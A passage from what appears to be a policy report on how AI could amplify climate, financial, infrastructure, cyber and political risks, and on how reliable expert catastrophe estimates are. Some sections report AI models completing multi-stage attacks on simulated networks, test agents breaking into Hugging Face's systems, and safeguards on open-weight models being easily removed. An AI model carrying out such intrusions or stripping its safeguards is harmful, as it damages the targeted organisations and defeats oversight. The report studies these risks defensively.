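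Data centres could contribute much more over a longer period if they keep growing fast. If their electricity use kept rising by 17% a year and electricity became no cleaner, they would emit about 1,000 Mt in 2035, or 3% of today's global total. By 2050 they would use nearly 25,000 TWh a year, almost as much as the whole world uses now, and emit more than 10,000 Mt. Few industries grow this fast for 25 years, and shortages that are already slowing construction make it less likely. But the IEA thinks demand after 2030 could exceed its projections, so its figures are much more reliable for the next ten years than for the 30 years that Congress asked about.

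### Strain on local grids and water

Data centres can cause serious local problems long before they have much effect on the global climate, because companies build many of them in the same few places. Planned capacity in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland far exceeds what the local grids can support, though the IEA expects companies won't build all of it. Data centres account for nearly half of the expected growth in electricity demand to 2030 in the United States, but only about a tenth worldwide.

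AI data centres are also difficult for a grid to supply. Their demand can repeatedly swing by more than half of their rated capacity within a second, so they need batteries or other storage to smooth it out. New demand can raise electricity prices where supply is already tight.

Many data centres also use water to cool their servers. The effect on people living nearby depends on how much water the area has and who else needs it, so a global average would be of little use to them.

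This local strain could make a climate disaster more severe even if AI had no measurable effect on temperature. During a heatwave, people need more electricity for air conditioning and often more water. If data centres had already taken up the spare capacity, a power cut would be more likely when it would do the most harm. Governments can reduce this risk without waiting for global emissions to fall. The IEA suggests, for example, that grid operators offer faster connections to data centres that agree to cut their demand when electricity is short.

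## Finance, infrastructure and public life: how regulators assess AI's destabilising effects

Researchers can measure AI's effect on the climate in tonnes of CO₂, but nobody has a comparable unit for the stability of a banking system or of public life. Willis and colleagues nevertheless expect AI to put economic, political and infrastructure systems at risk as more of them come to depend on it. They think whether a disruption becomes a global catastrophe will depend more on how weak and connected these systems are than on any revolutionary ability of AI.

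Financial regulators can best test that claim, because they studied how one firm's failure spreads to others long before they worried about AI. Infrastructure officials have less evidence, and in most countries no single body is responsible for the stability of public life.

### Four ways AI could spread trouble through finance

The Financial Stability Board coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its report *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) identifies four weaknesses that existed before AI but that AI could amplify: dependence on a few suppliers, similar behaviour across markets, cyber attacks, and models with errors that firms can't easily detect.

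The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole UK financial system, set out a similar list in April 2025. By July 2026, the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) had added a detailed study of what would happen if investors lost confidence in AI companies. The table combines the two bodies' main concerns with evidence from 2026.

| Channel | How trouble would spread | Evidence in 2026 |
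| --- | --- | --- |
| Similar models acting alike | Many firms sell the same assets at the same time | Trading firms use autonomous AI mainly for research, coding and surveillance, not for fully autonomous trading |
| Few suppliers | One outage stops services at many banks | Outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services |
| Cyber attack | Attackers exploit a flaw in software that many firms use | Models complete simulated attacks on undefended networks |
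| Falling asset prices | Investors who lose money on AI companies sell other assets too | Sharp falls in AI shares, with little effect on other markets |

The first three dangers grow as AI becomes more capable and more widely used. Falling asset prices are a danger mainly if AI turns out to be less useful or less profitable than investors expect. A regulator therefore can't use one forecast of AI progress as the worst case for every danger.

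Regulators also know too little about how firms use AI. The FSB found that national authorities collected data only irregularly, often from a narrow group of firms. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025), the FSB's October 2025 study on how to monitor adoption again drew attention to the small number of suppliers.

### From one model's decision to a market-wide loss

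Financial firms could end up with similar models because they copy competitors or find that only a few products are good enough. They may also use different products without knowing that the developers trained them on the same data. The FSB warned that a shock to firms with the same models and data could affect them "as if" they were a single institution.

An invented example shows how this could turn a small fall in prices into a large one. Suppose 50 funds own the same shares, and each fund that sells pushes the price down another 0.2 percentage points. The funds use different models, so the first sells after a fall of 2%, the next after 2.4%, the next after 2.8%, and so on. Bad news causes a 2% fall. The first fund sells and the total fall reaches 2.2%, which isn't enough to make the second fund sell, so the selling stops.

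If all 50 funds used a model that sold after a 2% fall, the same news would make them all sell. Their sales would add 10 points to the fall, bringing it to 12%. This could happen without the model malfunctioning, because selling after a 2% fall might be sensible for one fund but disastrous when all 50 do it.

Borrowing could then spread the loss to other markets. A fund that bought $100 of shares with $80 borrowed and $20 of its own money would have $88 of shares after the fall, and only $8 would be its own. To return to its original ratio of debt to assets, it would have to sell $48 of shares, leaving $40. If it couldn't find buyers for the shares, it might sell government bonds instead. Governments would then have to pay more to borrow, even though the bad news had nothing to do with them.

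Part of this chain has already occurred without AI. The Bank of England found that hedge funds had greatly increased their borrowing to buy shares. It also found that hedge funds amplified movements in UK government bonds by reducing their debts when conflict in the Middle East unsettled markets in 2026. Evidence for the first step is missing, because few firms seem to let AI trade on its own.

AI could also make markets more diverse. The FSB thought customised tools might help investors develop different strategies. It also thought firms that used language models only to draft documents or find information would hardly affect market correlations. The Bank of England is trying to find out which effect is stronger. Its deputy governor Sarah Breeden said tests would focus on "herding", which could make sell-offs worse in a crisis, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is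 Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). In a joint experiment called Project Logos, researchers will let language models manage investments in a simulated market and observe how they behave together.

### What Knight Capital's loss left out

Willis and colleagues draw a lesson about AI from Knight Capital, an American trading firm that lost $440 million in one day in 2012 after it began using new high-speed trading software with an unnoticed fault. Knight's program followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, so the case is better evidence of the danger of speed in automated trading than of the danger of AI.

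The loss nearly destroyed Knight, and investors had to rescue it within days. But much of the money went to the traders on the other side of its deals, who had sold to Knight at high prices or bought from it at low ones. Other firms used different software and did not make the same mistake. Once Knight's staff found the fault, they could stop the bad trades by switching off their own system.

A systemic version would require many firms to have the same fault and enough debt that their losses forced them to sell other assets. The losses would also have to grow faster than people could stop them. But if many firms used their emergency "kill switches" at once, buyers as well as sellers would disappear, which the FSB thinks could deepen a crisis.

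Exchanges already have a partial defence in circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too quickly and give staff time to find a faulty program. A pause does not cancel debts, though, so a fund that owed money before the pause would still have to sell assets after it.

### Falling prices of AI companies

AI companies make up about half the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, up from a quarter in 2022. The index accounts for around half the value of the world's listed shares, so the AI companies in it are worth roughly a quarter of the world total.

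Bank of England staff studied a scenario in which investors decide that AI will be less productive and profitable than they had hoped. American shares fall by 45% over six quarters, and companies pay an extra 3.5 percentage points to borrow compared with safe borrowers. UK output falls by 2.2 percentage points. Higher borrowing costs cause about half of the damage, and the fall in shares causes about 36%.

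British banks had withstood tougher scenarios in earlier stress tests, and the committee concluded that a fall in share prices alone was unlikely to threaten UK financial stability directly. However, the staff's model assumed that the British and American government bond markets kept working well, so the scenario leaves out disruption in those markets, the step most likely to turn a recession into a financial crisis. The Bank acknowledged that the consequences could have been more serious if those markets had come under pressure.

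Debt makes that step more plausible. The largest builders of data centres were on course to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). They also have obligations that don't appear as ordinary debt, such as commitments to rent buildings from other companies. World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫* gives the Bank of England's estimate that their debts and these commitments together exceed $4 trillion. Some lenders may not know how much they would lose if demand for AI fell short of expectations.

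Most of the debt also has a term of more than ten years, while an AI data centre can become outdated sooner if it can't support the latest chips. The building could then be worth much less than the lender is still owed.

Markets provided a partial test in late 2026. Major share indices fell by around 4–6% over three months as investors worried about AI companies, but the effects on other markets were limited, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. World Journal reported that companies in the Nasdaq Composite, another American index, lost more than $4 trillion in value in a week before partly recovering. That loss was about 9,000 times Knight's but did not cause a financial crisis.

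The size of a loss is therefore a poor guide to whether it will spread. The $10 trillion threshold for a global catastrophe in the United Nations paper would also be hard to apply to share prices, because investors can lose trillions of dollars on paper and regain part of it within days while hospitals and factories continue as normal.

### Warnings about models with strong cyber abilities

Financial regulators became much more concerned about cyber attacks after April 2026, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said Anthropic may have "found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open".

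Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that in May the Bank of England, the finance ministry and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) jointly warned that leading models already had greater cyber abilities than a skilled practitioner, and worked faster and at lower cost. They said these abilities could "amplify cyber threats" to firms and financial stability if criminals used them. In the text published by the FCA, they advise firms to consider automated defences that can respond as quickly as an AI-driven attack.

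Officials were more cautious in July, when Bailey (2026), in *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, told the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee that success in simulations did not show that models could reliably attack well-defended targets. Both statements can be true if the May comparison covers separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and the July statement covers a complete attack. A bank manager who read only the May statement could easily have thought that complete attacks were already routine.

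The same models can help defenders, but the flaws they find also create work. By 22 May, Anthropic had used Mythos to find 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and had reported 1,596 of them to the software's maintainers. Someone has to check that each flaw is real, fix it and make sure the fix doesn't break anything else.

The Bank therefore thinks that AI could cause systemic problems even if criminals never use it. Suppose one software fix in 1,000 causes an outage. A bank that installs 50 fixes a month would expect an outage every 20 months. If it had to install 1,000 a month, it would expect one every month. Rushing the tests would probably also make each fix riskier.

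The Financial Policy Committee described three possible futures, without saying how likely each is:

- Defenders find and fix flaws faster than attackers can use them, though constant repairs put firms under strain.
- Large banks protect themselves well, but a failure at a shared supplier, or in energy or telecoms, disrupts many of them at once.
- Attackers quickly gain access to much better models, unrepaired flaws pile up, and a system-wide failure becomes more likely.

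The outcome depends on how much the models improve, how soon attackers can use them, and how fast firms adapt. Developers restrict access to their strongest models, but the Bank cites evidence that open-weight models, which people can download and modify, are only four to eight months behind. The safeguards on open-weight models are often easy to remove. The restrictions therefore delay attackers, and firms have to use that time to improve their defences.

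Regulators have less influence over suppliers than over banks. Britain has a regime for supervising "critical third parties", the technology companies whose failure could disrupt the financial system. In April the Treasury Committee criticised the finance ministry for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies into the regime by the end of 2026. Bailey wrote on 9 July that he expected the ministry to name companies within days. He also warned that some important suppliers might be too small to qualify.

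*Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, by Milliken and Seers, reports that outages at Microsoft and Google led the Bank, in its next assessment in November, to warn firms against depending on a single provider of critical software. A firm can follow that advice only if it can find a second supplier that doesn't depend on the first.

### Infrastructure and the missing measurements

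The US Department of Homeland Security published AI safety guidelines for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure in April 2024. It divided the risks into attacks using AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in how people design or install AI.

Each type needs a different defence. If criminals use AI to find a way into a water company's network, the company has to repair the network, whether or not it uses AI itself. If attackers tamper with the data that trains a power company's intrusion detector, the detector may miss a real attack, so the company has to protect the data and keep another way of spotting intruders. Design failures happen without an attack. For example, a program trained on mild winters might predict too little demand for electricity during a severe freeze.

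These categories are useful for a company choosing safeguards, but they don't show how large each risk is. The department was supposed to get that information from the federal agencies responsible for each type of infrastructure. Under President Biden's 2023 order on AI, those agencies had 90 days to deliver their first assessments and had to repeat them at least once a year.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the first assessments in December 2024. All of them identified ways the sectors could use AI, but none fully measured risk by combining the harm an event would cause with its likelihood. The agencies also could not properly match safeguards to risks, because they had not established which risks were largest.

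The short deadline was one reason, but the GAO also blamed the department's instructions, which did not cover everything a sound assessment needs. In August 2024 the department issued a revised template that fixed some of the gaps but still did not fully explain how to identify risks and their likelihood. The department accepted the GAO's recommendation to correct this, but a month later President Trump revoked Biden's order, which ended the requirement to repeat the assessments every year.

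Without those measurements, officials have no baseline for judging how much AI adds to the risk of, for example, a water system failing.

Willis and colleagues illustrate why local conditions matter with an attacker who could send people fake offers of cheap electricity to increase their use at peak times. Suppose a city can supply 1,000 megawatts and expects peak demand of 950. If the messages persuaded 10,000 people to charge their cars at 7 kilowatts each, demand would rise by 70 megawatts and exceed supply. The same messages would cause no shortage at night, when demand was 600 megawatts. AI could make the messages more convincing, but whether they caused a blackout would depend on the city's spare capacity.

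### The AI Security Institute's network attacks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has better evidence on what AI can do in an attack. Two years before the Bank's July 2026 assessment, leading models could complete only short, separate cyber tasks. In 2026 the institute found that the latest models could carry out multi-stage attacks with little human help.

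One of its tests involved reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without seeing its original code. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, compared with around 12 hours for a human expert. That is about 70 times as fast, although the figure comes from a single task.

The institute also built two "cyber ranges", or simulated company networks. To complete one, a model has to plan a long attack, move through the network and recover from its mistakes. Recent models completed both ranges, and no earlier model had completed either. Completing a range is harder than scoring well on separate puzzles, because a model can be good at each step and still fail to connect them.

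But the networks were small and undefended. In a real company, security staff might notice the intruder, disconnect a computer or change a password halfway through the attack. If a model never made a mistake but defenders had a 10% chance of stopping it at each of 20 steps, it would have only about a 12% chance of finishing (0.9²⁰). Tests on undefended networks don't measure how likely defenders are to stop an attack.

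An attacker doesn't need every attempt to work. A criminal with a 12% chance of breaking into each of 100 similar companies would expect to get into about 12. A model too unreliable for an attack on a particular power station could therefore still be dangerous to small companies as a group. If some of those companies supplied software to larger ones, the damage could spread to firms with much stronger defences.

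The institute also gave several reasons why its tests might underestimate the models' peak ability. The longest task in one of its test collections would take a person only 12 hours. Once models regularly complete tasks of that length, the collection cannot measure any ability beyond that.

The tests show how much of an attack a model can carry out with little human help, but not how many criminals use such models or how often real defences stop them. The evidence now extends beyond simulations. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, a case that a later section examines. This one success does not show how often agents would break into well-defended companies.

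### Political interference and persuasion

Officials have assessed AI in public life mainly as a tool for deception. The UK's 2026 register includes interference in democracy, and American intelligence agencies gave deepfakes much more attention in 2024 than in 2026. These assessments describe what hostile groups might do but contain little evidence of how much AI changes voters' behaviour.

Willis and colleagues cite Argentina's 2023 presidential election, in which one campaign made a deepfake video of its opponent appearing to explain how a market in human organs would work. The case shows that politicians will use the technology, but not that the video changed the result.

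They also describe how AI can divide people without deceiving them. Social media companies earn more from advertising when people spend longer on their sites, so they train their algorithms to increase engagement. Because people engage more with divisive posts, the algorithms show them more of these, which can divide society even if nobody intends it.

Willis and colleagues also suggest that wider use of AI could cause civil conflict and strengthen fascist institutions. They cite research in which AI systems influenced political opinions, but the gap between this evidence and the predicted harm is larger than in any other part of their argument.

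In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues, including staff of the AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, published *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. They found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

The donations are especially useful evidence because they cost participants money. A participant who only reports a new opinion may be trying to please the researcher, or may forget it the next day. The experiments also compare AI with the skilled persuaders a campaign would otherwise employ, while many earlier studies compared it with ordinary writing.

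In another experiment, published in 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A campaign that cared only about winning might therefore spread false claims without intending to.

However, participants in a study agree to take part and pay attention. A real campaign has to get people to start a conversation, and its opponents can use AI too. Suppose 2% of 10 million voters talk to a campaign's chatbot and 5% of those switch to its candidate from the main rival. Each of these 10,000 people takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the margin changes by 20,000 votes. This could decide a very close election but would not change the result of most.

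A manipulated election would lead to social breakdown only if large numbers of people also rejected the result, and courts, the police and local officials failed to settle the dispute peacefully. AI might contribute to each of these failures by making evidence harder to trust. Experiments on individual persuasion can't measure that effect, because it depends on how people respond to one another over months or years.

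A more immediate risk is that false information makes another emergency worse. If a cyber attack closed one bank, convincing fake announcements that others were about to close could persuade those banks' customers to withdraw their money, causing a real shortage of cash. AI would need to fool people for only a few hours, without changing their political beliefs.

### Testing the claim about connectedness

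A simple model of spreading failures shows why Willis and colleagues emphasise connections. Suppose each failing firm causes, on average, *r* other firms to fail. If *r* is below 1, one initial failure leads to an average of 1 ÷ (1 − *r*) failures in total, including the first. At *r* = 0.5 the total is 2, and at *r* = 0.9 it is 10. If *r* is 1 or more, failures can keep spreading until someone intervenes or few firms are left.

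If AI doubled the number of initial failures in a system where *r* is 0.5, the total would rise from 2 to 4. If the number of initial failures stayed the same but firms became more closely connected and *r* rose to 0.9, the total would rise from 2 to 10. A few initial failures in a tightly connected system can therefore do more damage than many in a loosely connected one.

Events in 2026 fit this part of the claim. The Nasdaq fell very sharply, but other markets coped. The UK bond market also withstood the shock from the Middle East, and the Bank of England attributes this partly to reforms that had strengthened pension-related and money market funds. The same shocks could have caused a crisis if those funds had been weaker.

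The claim is less convincing when it treats AI's abilities and a system's weaknesses as separate causes. AI models found long-standing flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, and in FFmpeg, a heavily tested collection of video software. These flaws did little harm while nobody knew about them, but they became a practical weakness once a model could find them, even though the software had not changed.

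AI can also create connections. If hundreds of banks adopt the same model or cloud provider, their computers may all fail at the same time, even if the banks never lend to one another. In the formula, AI would raise *r* as well as the number of initial failures. Willis and colleagues would be right that connectedness caused the damage, but much of that connectedness would be the result of AI.

In the Bank of England's cyber scenarios, two of the three factors that separate the best case from the worst are how quickly AI improves and how soon attackers get access to it. Good defences would help in every scenario, but a firm that can fix all its security flaws in time today might fall behind if a better model found ten times as many.

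The claim is therefore more useful for preparing than for forecasting. To judge how likely a catastrophe is, a government has to know what AI can do as well as where its power grid or banks are weak. But it can plan for the consequences without knowing the cause, as with the annex that Congress required. The Bank is considering whether some essential financial services need a stand-in system that could provide a minimum level of service after an attack. Such a system would help only if it did not depend on the same software as the one it replaced.

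## Independent probability estimates and how far they can be trusted

Official assessors usually explain how AI could worsen a disaster without saying how likely the disaster is. Independent researchers have been more willing to give estimates, which they collect from specialists, skilled forecasters or AI researchers. Published estimates of the chance of a catastrophe involving AI by 2030 range from 0.01% to more than 20%. Much of this spread comes from different definitions of catastrophe, but some reflects real disagreement.

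### The forecasting tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either specialists in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons, or superforecasters, whose strong records come from short-range predictions. They debated their forecasts and could earn money by persuading others. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity (about 800 million people today) within five years.

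The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reported that the median specialist gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

The two groups were furthest apart on AI. Specialists put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, higher than their 8% for nuclear war, while superforecasters put it at 2.13%, lower than their 4% for nuclear war. Superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe from engineered pathogens at 0.8% and from natural ones at 1%.

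Specialists and superforecasters both expected most of the danger from AI to come later in the century. Specialists put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35%, and superforecasters put it at 0.01%. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was 50 times as likely as an AI catastrophe by 2030, but less than twice as likely by 2100.

Few participants changed their minds. Those who gave high probabilities for AI also tended to give high probabilities for pandemics and nuclear war, so some of them may have been more pessimistic about everything. If the same person estimated the probability of a disaster with and without AI's contribution, general pessimism would raise both estimates and partly cancel out of *k*.

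The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its figures are now most useful as a record of what informed people expected in 2022.

### Ord's estimates and the AI Impacts surveys

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the total existential risk over the next hundred years at 1 in 6, and warned that his estimate for any single hazard could easily be three times too high or too low. These are one author's judgements, but other researchers often quote them. The table shows three of his estimates beside the superforecasters' medians. Readers of the tournament announcement also compared the medians with Ord's estimates in the comments.

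| Hazard | Superforecasters: catastrophe by 2100 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Ord: existential catastrophe, 2021–2120 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 10% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 0.1% |

Ord and the superforecasters nearly agree about the probability of extinction-level nuclear war, but his figure for engineered pathogens is more than 300 times theirs. They probably disagree about biology itself, because Ord's wider definition of catastrophe could explain the gap only if it mattered much more for pathogens than for nuclear war.

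The research group AI Impacts surveys people who publish at leading machine learning conferences. The US assessment reported the 5% medians from the group's 2016 and 2022 surveys. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts collected answers from 2,778 researchers. The median respondent again gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean was higher, at about 16%, because a minority gave very high figures.

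These researchers know how AI systems work, but few of them study wars, pandemics or societal collapse, so their answers are better evidence of how worried AI researchers are than of how likely a catastrophe is.

### The Delphi study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the MIT study mentioned earlier for its high figures, is the most detailed recent exercise. This joint project of MIT and the University of Queensland used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

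The experts rated the severity of only those risks they knew about, from a list of 24 kinds of AI risk that ranged from discrimination to cyberattacks. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once for "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts by governments and organisations. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left these efforts vague, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

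Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The table shows the average estimate for five of these risks, with 95% confidence intervals where the study's main text includes them.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
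| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |

With pragmatic mitigations, every risk fell, but none fell below 5%. Five stayed above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). One expert wrote that inequality is "deeply entrenched in economic and social systems", and others thought technical safeguards could do little about the concentration of power.

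The largest falls were in risks that started high. Saeri and colleagues point out that these had more room to fall, but that can't be the whole explanation. The figure for competition fell by 58% of its starting value and the figure for concentration of power by only 39%, although both started at nearly the same level. Experts seem to have thought that slowing a race between developers would be easier than reversing a build-up of power.

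"Weapons and cyberattacks" is the category that best matches the idea of AI as a risk amplifier. But the experts did not estimate how likely such attacks would be without AI, so the 21% does not measure how much AI adds to the risk.

### What the definition of catastrophe explains

The main exercises asked about very different events.

| Exercise | Outcome | Period | Estimate for AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
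| Tournament, AI specialists | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | To 2030; to 2100 | 0.35%; 12% (medians) |
| Tournament, superforecasters | The same | To 2030; to 2100 | 0.01%; 2.13% (medians) |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power | No date | 5% (median) |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe | 2021–2120 | 10% (one person) |
| Saeri and colleagues | More than a million deaths, or $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to society | To 2030 | Up to 21.5% for one risk (mean) |

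A million deaths falls in the lowest mortality band of the 2024 US assessment, "millions or fewer". The financial threshold of $100 billion is one-hundredth of the $10 trillion in the United Nations paper discussed earlier. Damage from Hurricane Katrina in 2005 exceeded the threshold, but few people would call the hurricane a global catastrophe. If losses on paper count, the recent fall in the Nasdaq was about 40 times the threshold.

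An event could also qualify without causing deaths or measurable financial losses. The scale's examples include a "total surveillance state" and "multiple countries without power". The blackout that hit Spain and Portugal for most of a day in April 2025 arguably fits the second, although the heading above that example refers to a continental or global collapse.

For deaths, it is possible to estimate roughly how much of the gap between the Delphi study and the tournament this explains. Statisticians have found that the chance of a war exceeding a given death toll is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of that toll. If AI disasters followed the same pattern, raising the threshold from 1 million deaths to 800 million would divide the probability by about 28 (√800). The Delphi study's highest figure would fall from 21.5% to about 0.8%.

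The adjusted Delphi figure is only about twice the 0.35% that AI specialists gave in the tournament, so the definition could account for most of that gap, but it is still about 76 times the superforecasters' 0.01%. If the pattern were steeper, so that a disaster 800 times as deadly was 800 times less likely, the Delphi figure would fall to 0.03%, well below the specialists' estimate and about three times the superforecasters'. Nobody knows which pattern AI disasters would follow, but a large part of the apparent disagreement clearly comes from the threshold.

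Another part of the difference comes from how the researchers combined the answers. The tournament's figures are medians, while Saeri and colleagues report means. If eight experts gave a risk 2% and two gave it 80%, the median would be 2% and the mean 17.6%. The Delphi experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes, so their medians would probably be lower than the published means.

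The 12% average for environmental harm may combine answers to two quite different questions, because experts could have read the scale differently. An expert thinking of the most severe example, "global ecological collapse", should have given a very low probability for the next five years, since data centres add so little to warming. Someone thinking of monetary damage could have given a high probability. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2023 that each tonne of CO₂ does around $190 of damage over time. At data centres' current 180 million tonnes a year, five years of emissions would do about $171 billion of damage, though only part of that is due to AI.

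### Why the 24 figures cannot be added up

Eighteen risks with a 10% chance each would add up to 180%, which is impossible for a probability. The estimates can't be added because several of the catastrophes could happen together, and because one event could belong to several categories. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". The figure for competition between developers probably overlaps with both too, since competition causes harm by encouraging companies to release unsafe systems. Adding these figures would count some of the same harm more than once, the same problem that makes amplifiers difficult to put on a risk register.

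If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If they all occurred together or not at all, the combined chance would be no higher than that of the most likely risk, 21.5%. The study can't show where the total lies between these figures, because the experts did not estimate it and different groups of them rated different risks (34 rated environmental harm and 163 rated the lack of transparency in AI systems).

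University of Queensland (2026) nevertheless reduced the figures to a single number, announcing that the experts saw "at least a 10 per cent probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI" over five years. "At least 10%" was the level that each of 18 separate risks had reached, not the experts' estimate for AI as a whole. The announcement is not false, because the combined chance can't be lower than the chance of any one risk.

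### Who answers and how the question is worded

People who study a danger are often those who already worried about it. About 42% of the tournament's specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The effective altruism movement has long treated AI as a leading existential risk. A reader quoted these figures from the tournament report below the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. Another reader pointed out that 51% of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the specialists who finished may have been unusually interested in existential risk.

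The Delphi study has similar problems. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people directly or through colleagues' recommendations, and 20% completed the survey. Others volunteered or joined through professional networks. The experts rated only risks in their own areas, so most of the people who rated a risk had chosen to work on it.

Specialists could be right despite the selection effect. Some may have entered the field because good evidence persuaded them that it mattered, and a generalist might struggle to tell 24 technical risks apart. But selection makes a large number of respondents less reassuring than it looks, because surveying 2,000 worried people instead of 272 would not make the sample more representative.

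Small changes in a question can also change the estimates enormously. When the tournament's organisers surveyed members of the public about extinction, the typical estimate was about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when they answered in percentages. The odds version also included examples of very rare events, which may have mattered more than the format. An institute employee, writing in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. He expected it to be smaller among specialists and superforecasters, but nobody had tested that.

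Even AI researchers give inconsistent estimates. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median estimate was 5% for human extinction or a similar loss of power from any AI advance, but 10% when the question specified that people would be unable to control the AI. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. Different respondents answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but naming a specific cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine.

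The Delphi format may also have pushed answers upwards, because experts who tend to put a few points in every box will give even an unlikely catastrophe several per cent. An expert with no idea how severe a risk was could have divided the 100 points evenly among the five severity levels, giving 20 to "catastrophic", which almost exactly matches the study's highest averages. The experts did not simply do this, since their average severity scores for the top risks were near 3.5 out of 5 and an even division gives 3.

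Saeri and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and describe their figures as summaries of belief, not measured frequencies. They are less careful when they compare the figures with rules used in other industries. On the study's website, MIT states that most risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", which would trigger compulsory safeguards. Such a rule makes sense for a defined accident whose frequency engineers have estimated, but it is much harder to apply to an average of opinions about outcomes ranging from a blackout to the end of democracy.

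### The argument that these probabilities are too unreliable for policy

In a 2024 essay, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should not base policy on probabilities of existential risk from AI. They distinguish three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with accidents, but AI has never caused an extinction. The second is to calculate from physical laws, as astronomers do with an asteroid's path, but no comparable theory predicts what advanced AI will do. The third is personal judgement, which they think is no more trustworthy when expressed as a number.

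Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a good record on ordinary questions shows skill at judging very rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives 100 events a 1% chance each and none of them happens. This would occur about 37% of the time if every forecast were correct (0.99¹⁰⁰), and usually if the true chance were a hundred times lower. Researchers would need a very long record to tell the two cases apart, and no such record exists for global catastrophes.

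Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is partly about democratic legitimacy. A government that restricts what people may build or publish owes them reasons they can examine, and an expert's intuition doesn't provide these. They therefore favour policies that would be useful across a wide range of risk estimates, including very low ones. RAND's researchers avoided probabilities for similar reasons, though they were comparing AI with other hazards.

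The argument is much stronger for extinction than for the disasters that AI might amplify. Cyberattacks, disease outbreaks and false alarms happen often enough for analysts to estimate at least part of the baseline risk from records. Analysts can also check a forecast that AI will double the number of successful cyberattacks on hospitals by 2028. The result would not establish the probability of a global catastrophe, but it would test one step that could lead to one.

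### The forecasters' reply and the first results

Forecasters accept that nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so they also ask shorter-term questions to learn over time whether accuracy on those predicts accuracy on the long-term ones. The tournament had 172 questions. Some reached their deadlines within three years, and others run to 2030 or 2050.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the first 38 results. Both groups badly underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

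| Result | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

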